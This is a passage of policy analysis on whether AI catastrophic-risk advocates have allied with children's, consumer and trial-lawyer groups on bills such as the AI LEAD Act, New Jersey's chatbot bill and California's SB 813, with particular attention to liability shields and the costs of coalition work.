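Other lists show less overlap. The endorsers of the AI LEAD Act that FedScoop names include the trial lawyers' association, the children's group Fairplay and two organisations that bring technology lawsuits, but no group that works mainly on catastrophic risk. Fairplay and two consumer and privacy organisations provided the model for New Jersey's chatbot bill. People concerned about catastrophe don't seem to have opposed these bills, and may just have been working on other things.

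Protection from lawsuits is the issue most likely to split such an alliance. In January 2026 the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Consumer Attorneys of California were listed as opponents of SB 813, but by July neither was. The published analyses don't give their reasons. They could plausibly have objected to what remained of the bill's liability shield, though the January version may already have dropped it. A catastrophic-risk group that accepted a liability shield in return for audits would probably lose its allies among parents and trial lawyers, who could then oppose the audits too.

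It is hard to tell whether either side has gained or lost by cooperating. The supporters of SB 813 got a law, but a voluntary one, and its weakness could be due to industry opposition just as easily as to compromise among campaigners. The groups' budgets and staff time would be better evidence, because they could show whether, for example, an AI-safety group cut its work on loss of control to lobby for a chatbot bill. None of the groups is known to have published such figures.
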